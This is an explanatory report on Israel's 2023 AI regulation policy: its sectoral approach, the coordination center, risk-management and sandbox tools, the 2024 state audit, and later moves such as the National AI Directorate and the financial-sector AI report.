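# Israel's 2023 AI policy: the coordination center, risk tools, sandboxes and international alignment it recommended, and how far they were carried out

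## What the 2023 policy recommended and what authority it has

Israel's 2023 AI policy is a government document about regulating artificial intelligence in the private sector. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology wrote it with the economic law department of the Ministry of Justice and published it in December 2023. The full text exists only in Hebrew, but the innovation ministry's English summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), focuses on the recommendations. The two ministries advised against a broad AI law for the time being and preferred to leave each field to its sectoral regulator, the authority that already supervises it, such as the banking supervisor or the health ministry. To keep those regulators' approaches consistent, the ministries proposed a coordination center, a shared method for assessing risk, supervised trials of new systems, and rules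 that fit with those of other countries.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, high-tech produces half of Israel's exports and 18% of its GDP, nearly twice the share in the United States. A rule that slows the industry therefore hurts the economy, but an AI system that refuses people loans or jobs for bad reasons also harms people. The ministries used "responsible innovation" for the idea that a government can pursue growth and protection together.

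### From Resolution 212 to the published policy

The policy originated in Resolution 212, a cabinet decision of 1 August 2021 available in English as the Government of Israel's *Government Resolution No. 212* (2023). The cabinet put the innovation minister in charge of government policy on AI regulation, data, ethics, civilian international cooperation and the use of AI in the civilian public sector. It told the minister to take account of principles that other countries accept, citing as an example the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. A team from several ministries, led by the innovation ministry's director general, had 180 days to submit recommendations. The minister then had to report to the government on the recommendations and give annual progress updates. The cabinet did not ask for a vote on the recommendations, which matters for the policy's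 standing.

Resolution 212 also started the first phase of a national AI research program through the Telem Forum, a voluntary body in which government agencies pool money for research infrastructure. Funding was capped at about NIS 550 million for 2021–2023. Most of the program concerned researchers, computing and language technology, but the innovation ministry led a component on creating a regulatory environment in which the field could develop.

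Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then the innovation minister, signed a draft policy for public comment on 30 October 2022, about fifteen months after the resolution. This date comes from the Hebrew text, the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology's *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* ("Regulation and ethics policy in the field of artificial intelligence in Israel", 2022). The later English summary dates the white paper to 17 November 2022, though both dates presumably refer to the same draft.

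Farkash-Hacohen wrote that there was no room at that stage for an AI-specific law covering every sector, because many other countries were also holding off and the technology was still at an early stage. She added that the position might change as the field matured. The draft already contained the ethical principles and the preference for sectoral regulators, along with plans for a risk-management tool, a knowledge and coordination center, two consultation forums and an active role in international standard-setting. A long professional annex reviewed existing Israeli law and the approaches of the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and Britain.

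The government changed in December 2022, and on 24 February 2023 the new cabinet adopted Resolution 173, published in English as the Government of Israel's *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023). In section 3 the cabinet noted that the inter-ministerial team had finished its work and directed the ministry to establish the center the draft had proposed, a governmental knowledge and coordination center for AI, with legal support from the Ministry of Justice. The center therefore had a cabinet mandate about ten months before the final policy appeared, but section 3 allocated no money to it. Elsewhere in the resolution the cabinet approved up to NIS 500 million for a second phase of the Telem program, for 2023–2026, and ordered a fund for regulatory experiments. The cabinet did not adopt the draft's regulatory or ethical principles.

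Ofir Akunis, the new innovation minister, endorsed the finished policy on 13 December 2023, according to IAPP. The ministry announced it on 17 December, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*. The policy was largely the draft that Farkash-Hacohen had put out for comment, according to Goldschmidt (2024), *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence*, a review for the Israeli parliament's research center. Farkash-Hacohen, by then chair of a parliamentary subcommittee on AI, had requested that review.

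### Why sectoral regulators, and why they need coordinating

The ministries identified seven challenges: discrimination, human oversight, explainability (whether anyone can give understandable reasons for a system's decision), disclosure that a person is dealing with AI, safety and reliability, accountability for harm, and privacy. They chose the word "challenge" because they wanted regulators to weigh benefits as well as risks. For instance, biased training data can lead a system to discriminate, but a carefully designed system can reduce existing discrimination.

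The ministries set out six regulatory principles. Most of the policy's structure follows from the first, which leaves the decision about new rules to the sectoral regulator. The ministries noted that contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy law already apply to AI, and that medicine, vehicle safety, banking and insurance have detailed rules of their own. In their view, new rules make sense where existing ones don't cover AI or give a bad result when applied to it. Whether that has happened depends on the field, so they wanted the authority responsible for each field to decide, based on concrete needs.

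There was also a commercial argument against a broad law. According to IAPP, foreign regulation is still changing and a statute is hard to amend, so an Israeli company could end up complying with a local AI law that doesn't match anything its customers abroad require. The Israel Tech Policy Institute attributes the lack of a broad law to the difficulty Israeli governments have in passing innovative legislation quickly. It cites the privacy law, which governments had amended narrowly since 2011 without comprehensive reform. I think the two explanations are compatible.

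Under a sectoral approach, several regulators may oversee the same AI system. If a bank uses AI to score credit applicants, the banking supervisor, the privacy authority and the consumer protection authority could each claim authority over the system, and each could define "risk" or "explanation" differently. A single law would settle such terms once, but without one, somebody has to keep settling them or companies will face overlapping and contradictory demands. The ministries therefore tied the sectoral approach to a uniform government policy and standing coordination mechanisms. They also wanted the government to reconsider periodically whether a broad law is needed, partly because some problems arise in every sector.

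The other difficulty is expertise. IAPP doubts that most regulators, with the possible exception of the privacy authority, have the skills to write AI guidance for their own fields, and expects some to avoid enforcement where no statute clearly empowers them. It predicts that contracts with foreign customers will do more than the policy to make Israeli companies careful. IAPP made this forecast soon after the policy was published, but its concern about skills is hard to dismiss because the policy depends on regulators being able to judge AI systems.

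The other five principles tell regulators how to act once they decide that a rule is necessary:

- International interoperability means keeping Israeli rules consistent, as far as possible, with those of leading countries and international organizations.
- Under the risk-based approach, a regulator weighs the risks of a specific use against its benefits and the available safeguards, so two uses of the same technology may face quite different rules.
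- Incremental development means regulating in steps and experimenting first, including through regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited trials under a regulator's guidance.
- Soft regulation means preferring non-binding tools where possible, such as ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation.
- Multistakeholder cooperation means consulting industry, academia, civil society and the public, with particular attention to smaller companies.

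### The seven recommendations

The ministries turned this approach into seven recommendations:

1. Establish a government policy framework for AI regulation, built on the six principles.
2. Adopt a common set of ethical AI principles.
3. Establish an AI Policy Coordination Center.
4. Map the uses of AI, and the problems they raise, in each regulated sector.
5. Set up a forum of regulators and a forum for public participation.
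6. Take an active part in developing regulation and standards in international forums.
7. Develop tools for responsible AI, including a risk-management tool.

Items 3, 6 and 7 come up again below, as do the sandboxes, which appear among the principles but not the numbered recommendations. Items 4 and 5 depend heavily on the center because the ministries wanted it to help regulators with the mapping and set up consultation forums.

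An outsider can easily check whether the coordination center exists, but the call to take an "active part" is much vaguer and so harder to check. The English summary sets no deadlines, though it calls for "immediate measures" on mapping. Goldschmidt similarly complains that Israel's AI strategy in general defines relatively few tasks and leaves much as declarations, whereas South Korea's has an appendix of 100 concrete tasks with a ministry responsible for each.

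### What the policy binds

The policy covers only the private sector. The ministries noted that some of it could also apply to public bodies, but the government was developing a separate policy for them. The Israel Tech Policy Institute regards this exclusion as a limitation, since the state's own use of AI can have far-reaching consequences for people.

Within the private sector, the ethical principles bind no one. There are six of them, adapted from the OECD's:

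- growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation
- respect for fundamental rights and the public interest
- equality and non-discrimination
- transparency and explainability
- reliability, security and safety
- accountability

The institute fairly points out that the first is more of a national goal than an ethical principle. The ministries wrote that the principles create no legal duty for regulators or organizations and should not be used to interpret the law. A bank therefore breaks no rule merely by ignoring the principle on explanations, though it may still break existing privacy or consumer law.

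The authority of the 2023 policy as a whole is less clear. One minister adopted it, whereas Resolutions 212 and 173 are decisions of the full cabinet. Akunis said he would seek a government decision to formalize the recommendations, but the government had not approved one when the institute wrote its review. The cabinet did make a narrower decision on AI on 22 December 2023, when it allowed a senior head of an AI division to be appointed without the standard civil service tender.

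The policy arguably has force without a further cabinet decision, because the cabinet had already put the innovation minister in charge of AI policy through Resolution 212 and had asked only for reports in return. IAPP accordingly treats the document as Israel's official AI policy from the day Akunis endorsed it. But many of the regulators it addresses answer to other ministers or have independent powers. A cabinet decision, which Akunis evidently wanted, would give them a stronger reason to follow the policy.

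The policy is not legislation, since the Israeli parliament did not pass it into law. AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, may give the opposite impression. It hosts a copy of the English summary by Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, and its entry labels the document "enacted" and gives the date as 18 December 2023.

### The 2024 audit and what came after

The State Comptroller, Israel's state auditor, examined the country's preparedness for AI from June 2023 to March 2024 and published the results in November 2024. The audit, summarized in English in the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dealt mainly with national strategy, computing, language models, researchers and funding, and regulation was one subject among many. The auditors found that agencies had committed only about NIS 220 million of the NIS 550 million in the first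 phase of the Telem program. The full Hebrew report, the State Comptroller of Israel's *ההיערכות הלאומית בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (2024), lists the innovation, defense and finance ministries among the audited bodies, but not the Ministry of Justice, which had co-written the policy.

On regulation, the auditors found that the government had not approved the policy's principles by the time their fieldwork ended, about three months after the policy was published. Although the delay was short, they considered the gap serious because it left important parts of the policy without a basis in legislation or sectoral rules. They advised the two ministries to update the principles to reflect new technology and a recently signed international treaty, then submit them to the government for approval. They also told the ministries to consider either European-style legislation or sector-specific regulation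 based on risk. The ministries had already chosen the second option.

No report has turned up of the government approving, replacing or updating the policy since then, but it has moved responsibility for AI towards the prime minister. Golstein-Galperin (2025), in *הטמעת בינה מלאכותית בשירות הציבורי הישראלי במבט השוואתי*, a comparative review of AI in the Israeli public service, describes how the cabinet created a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office through Resolution 3375 of 21 September 2025. The resolution included regulation among the directorate's fields and transferred the innovation ministry's senior AI post to it. The following month, The Jerusalem Post quoted the Prime Minister's Office as calling the directorate "a central arm for promoting innovation, regulation, infrastructure, and research". The directorate's remit thus overlaps with the innovation ministry's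 policy.

In June 2026 the government approved a national AI program that the directorate had prepared. Israel National News lists eight key provisions, which concern computing, a quantum computer, international partnerships, training, the labor market, a national institute, cyber and physical AI, and public services. The 2023 policy is not among them, but the list covers only highlights, so the program may still contain something on regulation. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, from August 2026, describes a general plan with no itemized budget and warns that the directorate might not survive in the same form after the coming elections.

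## The coordination center: its design and what was set up

The coordination center has a stronger legal basis than the rest of the policy because the cabinet, in Resolution 173, ordered the innovation ministry to create it, but the cabinet did not require regulators to follow the center's advice.

### Seven functions and a steering committee

In the English summary, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology described the center as an expert body serving several agencies, run in collaboration with the economic law department of the Ministry of Justice. The summary listed seven functions for the center. Some need little more than knowledgeable staff, but others work only if the rest of the government cooperates.

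| Function | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Advise sectoral regulators on whether they need AI rules, and help develop them | Expertise, and regulators who ask for it |
| Promote coordination between agencies, to keep rules consistent and reduce overlaps | Regulators willing to change their drafts |
| Lead cross-government work to carry out the policy, and update the policy | Ministries willing to take on tasks |
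| Advise the government on AI regulation, and monitor how the policy is carried out | Expertise for the advice, information from regulators for the monitoring |
| Lead Israel's representation in international forums on AI regulation and standards | Agreement among ministries on who speaks for Israel |
| Publish information and tools for regulators and companies | Expertise |
| Set up consultation forums with industry, academia, civil society and government | Staff time, and participants who find it worth attending |

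The ministries wanted to staff the center with civil servants who know government policy, regulation, international and public relations, technology and law. A steering committee, chaired by a senior official of the innovation ministry, would oversee them. Its other members would be senior officials from the justice and finance ministries, the Regulatory Authority (which deals with the quality of government regulation), the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Agency and the Israel Innovation Authority (a statutory body that promotes innovation).

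The banking supervisor, the health ministry and the transport ministry are not on the committee. The Privacy Protection Authority is the only member that polices how companies use AI, and it does so across all sectors. A small committee can meet and decide more easily than one with dozens of regulators. But the regulators whose rules the center is supposed to coordinate have no say in running it, so they may treat its advice as the innovation ministry's opinion.

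The ministries wrote only that the center should have "sufficient budgetary resources". The summary gives no budget figure or number of posts, so nobody can compare what the center received with what its designers thought it needed.

### How the center would handle one rule

Suppose the banking supervisor is considering a rule on AI systems that score people who apply for loans.

The supervisor would start by finding out which banks use such systems, for what, and with what problems. The policy asks every regulator to do this mapping with the center's help, and the work requires experts. If the center has already helped another regulator survey its companies, it can pass on the questions that produced useful answers.

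The supervisor would then decide, with the center's advice, whether a new rule is needed at all. If the supervisor goes ahead, the center could show how other countries handle credit scoring and suggest non-binding guidance where that would be enough. It could also draw on a report about AI in financial services by the justice ministry's economic law department.

Coordination is the difficult stage. For example, the Privacy Protection Authority might want banks to explain every automated refusal individually, while the banking supervisor thinks a general description of the system is enough. The center could point out the conflict, bring the two together and propose common wording, but if neither gave way, it could do nothing more. Under the design in the English summary, a regulator has no duty to consult the center before issuing a rule or to answer its objections. The steering committee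 oversees only the center's work, not the regulators', so the dispute would have to go to ministers or the full cabinet.

Once the rule is in force, the center would monitor whether it fits the policy and advise the government on its findings. Those findings could also inform the periodic review of whether Israel needs a broad AI law. But the ministries did not require regulators to report to the center, so it would depend on published documents and whatever regulators chose to share.

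There is a reasonable case for a center this weak. A regulator may be more willing to show an early draft to an adviser than to a body that can veto it, and a veto would undercut the choice to let each sector decide for itself. According to the State Comptroller's full report, the innovation ministry told the auditors that governments taking the sectoral approach sometimes use a central hub to coordinate their regulators. The ministry gave Britain, the United States, Japan, India, Australia and Singapore as examples of the approach, though not necessarily of the hub. Still, voluntary coordination works less well when regulators disagree, which is when companies need it most.

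The innovation minister planned to seek a cabinet decision instructing regulators to follow the policy, and such a decision could have helped. In July 2024 the justice ministry told the auditors that it still wanted the government to adopt the recommendations.

The innovation ministry considered this less important because the cabinet had already assigned the innovation minister to write the policy. In December 2024 the ministry's chief of staff told a parliamentary committee that three ministers had approved the policy. The ministry's reply to the auditors makes clear that these were three successive innovation ministers. Their support shows that the policy survived a change of government, but it does not give the center any more authority over a regulator who answers to the health minister.

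### What the ministry built

The center existed by November 2024. The State Comptroller commended the innovation ministry for involving various bodies in its work on regulatory principles and for establishing a knowledge center on the regulation and ethics of AI. This is the only commendation in the English summary of an otherwise harsh audit. It is good evidence that the ministry had set something up, but it does not show that the center had improved any regulator's rules.

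The center's name varies. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, the minister who issued the 2022 draft, called it a "knowledge and coordination center" in her reply to the auditors, while the auditors and the ministry usually say "knowledge center". The shorter name is an abbreviation, so it is weak evidence of what the center was meant to do, though it fits the functions that need only expertise.

A more important difference is the center's scope. In their full report, the auditors wrote that the policy recommended a center to handle regulation, data policy, ethics, civilian international cooperation and the use of AI in the civilian public sector. The cabinet gave the innovation minister these same fields in Resolution 212. The seven functions in the English summary are narrower and concern regulation, standards and the policy itself. A small staff that had to help government offices adopt AI as well as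 advise the regulators of private companies would have less time for each.

In August 2024, the ministry told the auditors that it had set up an AI division and was recruiting skilled staff for it. By December it had a senior manager for AI regulation and policy, who attended the parliamentary hearing on the audit.

The ministry made its boldest claim about the center at that hearing. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 164 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2024), the minutes of the Israeli parliament's State Control Committee for 9 December 2024, record the chief of staff as saying that the center accompanies more than 200 regulators who will have to adapt to AI. She gave the number in a long list of achievements and did not explain "accompanies", which could mean anything from months of joint drafting to an invitation to a conference. The ministry's director general mentioned that the ministry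 had held a conference for regulators.

The AI division had still been recruiting four months earlier, so it is unlikely that the ministry was giving 200 regulators detailed help by December. Most probably had limited contact with the center, and a few had more. Even limited contact has some value, since a regulator who has never thought about AI at least learns whom to call, but it is much less than the advice on particular rules that the policy describes.

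Miki Levy, the committee's chair, seems to have reacted similarly to the presentation as a whole. He called it impressive and the opposite of what the auditors had told him, then asked the ministry for a position paper covering its policy, budgets and actions. He wanted the paper to contain data and no headlines.

Useful data on the center would include which regulators it had advised, which drafts it had commented on and what changes followed. A single case in which two regulators dropped conflicting definitions after the center stepped in would be better evidence than the figure of 200, because resolving such conflicts is the part of the center's job that regulators can't do alone.

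### The money for regulation

The clearest figure for regulation is the NIS 4 million allocated to creating a supportive regulatory environment in the first phase of the national AI program, according to the full audit report. This was less than 1% of the NIS 517 million agreement that the members of the Telem Forum signed in November 2021 to finance the phase together. The phase also included NIS 270 million for high-performance computing, NIS 180 million for Hebrew and Arabic language technology and NIS 62 million for training and recruiting researchers.

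The comparison is a little unfair, because a supercomputer costs far more than a team of lawyers and policy experts, and a few million shekels can pay for research, consultations and some staff. But the NIS 4 million was not a budget for the center. The Telem members agreed on that sum almost a year before the ministries published the draft proposing the center, and the first phase ended in December 2023, the month the final policy appeared.

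The second phase started late. The cabinet approved it in February 2023, in the same resolution that ordered the center's creation, but the Telem members did not sign their agreement until September 2024. The program therefore had no new agreement for most of the year when the ministry was recruiting for its AI division. This delay did not necessarily hold the center back, because the ministry could have paid for it from its own budget, although the cabinet had allocated no money to it.

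### The two forums

The policy calls for two forums. The first is for regulators, along with experts in technology, policy and law, who would learn from one another and keep their rules coherent. The second is for industry, academia and civil society, who would discuss AI policy openly, identify gaps and suggest responses.

At the December 2024 hearing, the chief of staff described one forum, with hundreds of representatives and hundreds of experts. She said its purpose was to keep the ministry up to date with developments around the world, and contrasted it with the European Union's decision to pass a law.

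This description is hard to match to either of the two forums in the policy because the chief of staff did not say which groups the representatives come from. If they come from government bodies, the ministry has built something like the regulators' forum. If they come from companies, universities and civil society groups, it is closer to the forum for public participation. The forum could also include both, but regulators may speak less freely about unfinished rules in front of the companies they supervise.

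The stated purpose is also narrower than what the ministries had promised. A network that keeps officials informed is useful in a field that changes this quickly, but the policy called for a forum where outsiders could point out what the government had missed and help decide what to do about it. Experts alone can't fill that role, because a computer scientist who can explain why a credit-scoring model makes mistakes doesn't represent the people who are denied credit.

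The ministry told the auditors that it had developed the policy over about two years, consulting academia and industry and inviting public comments. That kind of consultation ends when the document is published, but the policy called for a permanent arrangement. To judge whether the ministry has delivered one, a reader would want to know which civil society groups are members, whether members can put items on the agenda, and whether officials respond to their proposals.

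### Praise for the center, but nobody in charge

The auditors who praised the center also found that no government body had overall responsibility for drawing up the national AI program, leading it, pooling its budgets and supervising its progress.

These two findings are compatible because the center deals with rules and ethics, while the national program is mostly about computing, researchers and language technology. The center has no say over any of those areas, so even if it did its job perfectly, Israel would still have nobody responsible for making sure the supercomputer arrived on time.

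The Telem Forum's management structure for the program's first phase was to include a steering committee of its member bodies, a program manager, an advisory committee of experts, and teams for computing, researchers, language technology and regulation. The auditors noted that the structure carrying out the cabinet's AI decisions worked voluntarily and without budgetary authority. Regulation was thus assigned to both a team under the program manager and the center in the innovation ministry, neither of which could give orders to regulators.

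The innovation ministry and the auditors also disagreed about how much of AI policy the ministry was supposed to lead. In March 2024 the ministry said it was promoting only the fields the cabinet had assigned to it, which were ethics and regulation, international cooperation, and the use of AI in government. The auditors thought Resolution 212 had made it responsible for leading AI policy as a whole, and that it had narrowed its work to a few fields after the change of government. On their reading, the center resulted from that narrowing, since regulation was one of the few fields the ministry kept.

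The finance ministry told the auditors that it was not familiar with the national AI program that the innovation ministry had published in January 2023, which suggests that coordination was poor at the time. The policy gives the finance ministry a seat on the center's steering committee.

Ziv Katzir, who heads the national program at the Innovation Authority, rejected the auditors' finding at the December 2024 hearing. According to the Knesset minutes, he said that the program had NIS 1 billion over six years and a central administration coordinating eight bodies, and that it was about to meet all its targets for the third year. An official of the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, also praised the innovation ministry's leadership of the program. Katzir's reply shows that someone was managing the money the cabinet had approved, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint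 that nobody was responsible for AI policy beyond the program's projects.

The committee could not resolve the disagreement. Avigdor Lieberman, a former finance minister, asked for an explanation of who reports to whom and which cabinet decisions apply, and said he was lost despite all his work on the subject. Levy said he was lost too, and told the auditors and the ministry to meet and return with an agreed account.

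### The Prime Minister's Office steps in

Those who wanted someone in charge of AI disagreed about where in government to put that person. Lieberman wanted a cabinet decision confirming the innovation ministry as the coordinator of all AI work. He accused the Prime Minister's Office of an "imperialist tendency" to absorb subjects that it had no attention to spare for. The chair of the National Initiative, an expert project that began in 2018 at the prime minister's direction, had told the auditors that he wanted an administration inside the Prime Minister's Office. He wanted it to have "teeth" in the form of roughly NIS 5 billion, about half the budget that his project had recommended.

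The cabinet created the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office in September 2025. The innovation ministry had told the auditors in October 2024 that it aimed to publish an updated national program in the first half of 2025, but the government instead approved the directorate's program in June 2026.

The new directorate partly addresses the auditors' complaint that there was no lead body, at least on paper, but it also complicates the center's position. The ministries designed the center assuming that the innovation ministry ran AI policy, and they had that ministry chair the steering committee. The directorate is now responsible for regulation as well, yet the steering committee in the 2023 policy has no seat for the Prime Minister's Office itself. If the center stays in the innovation ministry, a regulator with a question about AI could reasonably ask either body and get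 different answers. Moving the center to the directorate would put it closer to the prime minister, whose backing could help in disputes between ministries, but would also tie it to a body whose future is uncertain.

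## Tools for regulators: a common risk method and regulatory sandboxes

Because the coordination center can't give orders, its influence depends largely on offering regulators something useful. The 2023 policy provided for two tools, the common risk method and regulatory sandboxes. There is far more evidence about the sandboxes than about the risk method.

### A shared vocabulary for risk

In the English summary, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology proposed a "risk management framework" with common terminology for regulators and companies. A company would use it to assess a particular use of AI and choose safeguards, and its regulator would use the same terms to check the company's work. The ministry wanted the coordination center to lead the project with regulators and other interested groups. The ministry did not specify the framework's contents, such as the number of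 risk levels or what a company should report.

The method would rely on each regulator's mapping of AI uses. The mapping would need to show what each system does, whom it affects and whether a person checks its output, because a list of products is not enough to judge risk. For example, a language model carries little risk when a bank uses it to summarize internal memos, and much more when the bank uses it to answer customers' questions about loans.

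It is unclear whether the center has produced the framework. Under *AI initiatives from Israel*, the OECD's policy database lists the national AI program, a business advice service, a consultation forum, a report on AI in finance and a tool that scans regulations to estimate compliance costs. None of these is a risk-management tool for AI. This is weak evidence that the framework has not been produced, because the database does not record everything Israeli ministries publish.

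There is similarly little evidence of mapping. In June 2026 the State Comptroller published the results of an AI readiness questionnaire that 70 public bodies had answered, including ministries, hospitals and large municipalities. But the questionnaire covered the bodies' own use of AI, so it doesn't show whether regulators know what is used in the sectors they oversee, such as which diagnostic systems private clinics have bought.

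### Illustration: a postal code in a credit score

The ministry gave the postal code as an example of hidden discrimination, because an address can reveal a person's ethnic group or social class. The example below uses an invented bank and invented figures to show how a common method could deal with the problem.

During the mapping, the bank tells its supervisor that it uses an AI model to score applicants for personal loans. The model uses income, debts, repayment history and postal code, and automatically refuses anyone below a set score. An entry of just "AI in lending" would have left out both the postal code and the automatic refusals.

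The bank then assesses the risk. A wrongful refusal can seriously harm an applicant, and the model repeats any error across thousands of cases. To test whether the model treats groups differently, the bank takes 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, matched for income, debts and repayment history. The model refuses 100 people from one group and 180 from the other. Since the applicants' finances are alike, the postal code is the likely cause of the difference.

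The simplest safeguard is to remove the postal code. The bank retrains the model without it, and refusals in the second group fall from 180 to 150, while the first group stays at 100. Part of the gap remains because another piece of data, perhaps the branch where the applicant opened an account, carries some of the same information. The bank removes that too, has a loan officer review refusals close to the threshold, and repeats the test. It also checks whether more borrowers now default, because the postal code may have carried some information about credit risk.

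Finally, the bank sends the supervisor a report giving the model's purpose and level of risk, the test results before and after the changes, the remaining gap, the person responsible and the date of the next test. If every bank reports in the same terms, the supervisor can see which bank has the largest gap and ask why.

Suppose that the banking supervisor and the Privacy Protection Authority each invent their own risk method. The supervisor defines risk by the harm a wrong decision does to a borrower, while the privacy authority defines it by the sensitivity of the data. The scoring model is high-risk for the supervisor but may be low-risk for the privacy authority, because people don't usually consider a postal code sensitive. The bank has to write two assessments of one system, and nobody can meaningfully combine the two authorities' counts of high-risk systems.

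The safeguards may also conflict. The bank can't compare refusals between ethnic groups unless it knows, or estimates, who belongs to which. The supervisor might require that comparison while the privacy authority tells the bank to delete the data it needs. A shared vocabulary would make clear that the two authorities are worried about different harms. They would still have to decide how much privacy to give up to detect discrimination, but they could look for a compromise, such as keeping the group data separate and using it only for tests.

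### How the financial regulators assess risk

Among the documents considered here, Israeli regulators' most detailed approach is for finance. An inter-ministerial team issued its final report, *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* (2025) ("Artificial intelligence in the financial sector"), in December 2025. Its members came from the justice and finance ministries, the banking supervisor and the authorities for securities, insurance and competition. The team described its work as a direct continuation of the 2023 policy. It also thanked Yosef Gedalyahu, the innovation ministry's senior manager for AI regulation, for his comments, so the ministry had at least some contact with the team.

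The team proposed that financial firms sort their AI systems by risk, for example into two levels, low-to-medium and high. A firm would consider the risk to customers, investors or the public, and separately the risk to itself. A model that forecasts a bank's cash needs, for instance, could endanger the bank without making any decisions about customers. High-risk systems would face stricter requirements for management and control.

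Firms would classify their own systems first, though a regulator could later require a different risk level or declare certain systems high-risk. This is sensible insofar as a firm knows its own systems best, but the firm also has a reason to choose the lower level, which brings lighter duties, and a regulator can't correct a classification it has never seen. Self-classification therefore works much better if the regulator has already mapped how the sector uses AI. After publishing a call for information and meeting many people from industry, academia and government, the team concluded that Israeli financial firms were adopting AI slowly and cautiously. Its report has only about a page on what those firms do with AI, so it isn't the detailed map the policy called for.

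The team's recommendations go well beyond a risk label. For the credit-scoring model above, the main ones are:

- **Discrimination:** Existing law applies whether a person or a model makes the decision. Firms should use representative training data and check the model's outcomes across groups, since a model that looks neutral can discriminate through proxy data.
- **Inferences:** When a high-risk system infers something about a person, the inference should be acceptable, relevant and reliable. A bank that guesses an applicant's reliability from an address could fail on any of these.
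- **Explanations:** Regulators should consider requiring individual explanations mainly for high-risk decisions that harm the customer, such as a refused loan. Even then, a firm could sometimes give a partial explanation or offer an adequate alternative, such as close control of the results.
- **Human involvement:** A person should take part in real time only in important, high-risk decisions where the AI plays a significant role and no adequate alternative exists. For other decisions, a review after a complaint may be enough.
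- **Responsibility:** A bank remains responsible to its customers even if it bought the model from another company.

This method is usable, but the team does not appear to have taken it from a common government tool. When the team summarized its risk-based approach, it cited the European Union's AI Act as the prominent example and mentioned no Israeli framework. The team's system has two levels of risk, while the AI Act has four.

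The report still shows that several regulators with different jobs can agree on terms. The agreement is weakest on privacy, where the credit-scoring example suggests it would be most useful, because the Privacy Protection Authority was not on the team, although two of its lawyers commented on the work. The recommendations are not yet rules. The team expected each regulator to adopt them as the technology developed and as suited the firms it supervised.

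### The sandbox call of July 2025

A risk assessment may miss problems that appear only when people use a system. In a sandbox, the regulator can observe the system in real or nearly real conditions, sometimes with a limited number of users, and use what it learns to write better rules. The company gets individual advice in return.

The national AI program's April 2025 status report, *התוכנית הלאומית לבינה מלאכותית* (2025) ("The National Program for Artificial Intelligence"), included sandboxes among its planned actions. On 8 July 2025 the center, in the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, invited government bodies to propose AI sandboxes. Its partners in the call were the Innovation Authority, the Regulatory Authority, the justice ministry's economic lawyers and the finance ministry's budget division.

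Ministries, their auxiliary units and statutory corporations could apply. The organizers excluded the defense ministry, the police and government hospitals, but a hospital could join a ministry's sandbox. A statutory corporation also had to show that the state had a lawful way to fund it, which could be an obstacle for an independent regulator. Companies, universities and civil society groups could not apply themselves and had to persuade the relevant government body to propose a sandbox.

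The center offered applicants an "accelerator", a preparatory program that ran until the application deadline. Experts would help officials analyze their first ideas and plans, and officials from different ministries could learn from one another. This was a reasonable response to regulators' shortage of expertise, but they had only until 24 July, 16 days after the call appeared, to say they wanted to take part.

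Each proposal could run to ten pages. A steering committee would compare the proposals on several criteria:

- **Impact:** How would the sandbox help innovation, society and the economy, and would the ministry become better at making AI policy and running trials by itself?
- **Maturity:** Were enough companies likely to take part, was their technology fairly advanced, and did the plan include milestones, measures of success and an answer to the risks, including risks to basic rights?
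- **Readiness:** Did the ministry have the staff, senior support, legal advice and authority to run the trial?
- **Cooperation and standing abroad:** Would other bodies take part, and would the project strengthen Israel's international position in AI?

The organizers published no weights for these criteria, so outsiders couldn't work out why one proposal beat another. The center chaired the committee, which also included the manager of the Telem AI program and representatives of the Innovation Authority, the Regulatory Authority and the justice ministry's economic lawyers.

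The grants were modest, at most NIS 1 million for all the winners together. The organizers expected to give each winner NIS 100,000 to 300,000, enough for three to ten projects. The money was for the regulator's own costs, such as expert opinions, technical support or a project manager. Winners would also receive professional guidance from the center and the Regulatory Authority, and legal support from the justice ministry. This advice may be worth more than the grant to a regulator that already has capable staff. A regulator without such staff would struggle to supervise a complicated AI system on NIS 100,000, though the organizers did ask applicants what they would add from their own budgets.

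### Why a regulator needs legal authority

The readiness criteria included the power to relax or adapt rules if the trial required it. A regulator can usually change its own directives, but it can't set aside a law passed by parliament to run a trial.

The financial team noted that an AI system working without human involvement in a licensed field, such as investment advice, might break the law. If a statute reserves that work for licensed people, the securities regulator needs statutory authority to let a company test an unlicensed AI adviser. Without it, the company could follow the regulator's instructions and still be acting illegally. A trial in which the regulator only advises the company on how to comply with existing rules doesn't raise this problem.

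Even a regulator with the power to grant exemptions can relax only the rules within its authority. A banking supervisor who lets a bank test a scoring model, for example, can't excuse the bank from privacy law. Sandboxes may also be unfair, since a company in one may gain an advantage over a competitor that has to follow every rule.

The justice ministry addressed these problems in a December 2024 guide, which the OECD summarizes in *Legal Guide for Designing Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). The guide contains models for writing sandboxes into laws and regulations, with examples from existing Israeli statutes. It covers who may participate, what the trial is for, who is accountable, and how to combine partial exemptions with risk controls. The Regulatory Authority published a practical guide to building a sandbox in January 2025, and the organizers of the July call recommended it to applicants.

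Regulators therefore had two guides before they had to write their proposals, but no general sandbox law. The OECD's summary, updated in December 2025, describes a law covering all sectors as still expected. Until parliament passes one, each regulator has to find authority in the laws of its own field, and a good proposal could fail for lack of that authority.

### Planned dates and confirmed events

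The organizers set a demanding timetable, and little of it has a confirmed result.

| Step | Date under the call | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the call | 8 July 2025 | Confirmed |
| Close applications | 16 October 2025 | Number of applicants unknown |
| Announce the winners | Expected 30 October 2025 | No announcement found |
| Start the sandboxes | Within six months of winning, so by about the end of April 2026 | No launch found that names this call |
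| Submit final reports | One year after the announcement, so about the end of October 2026 | No report found |

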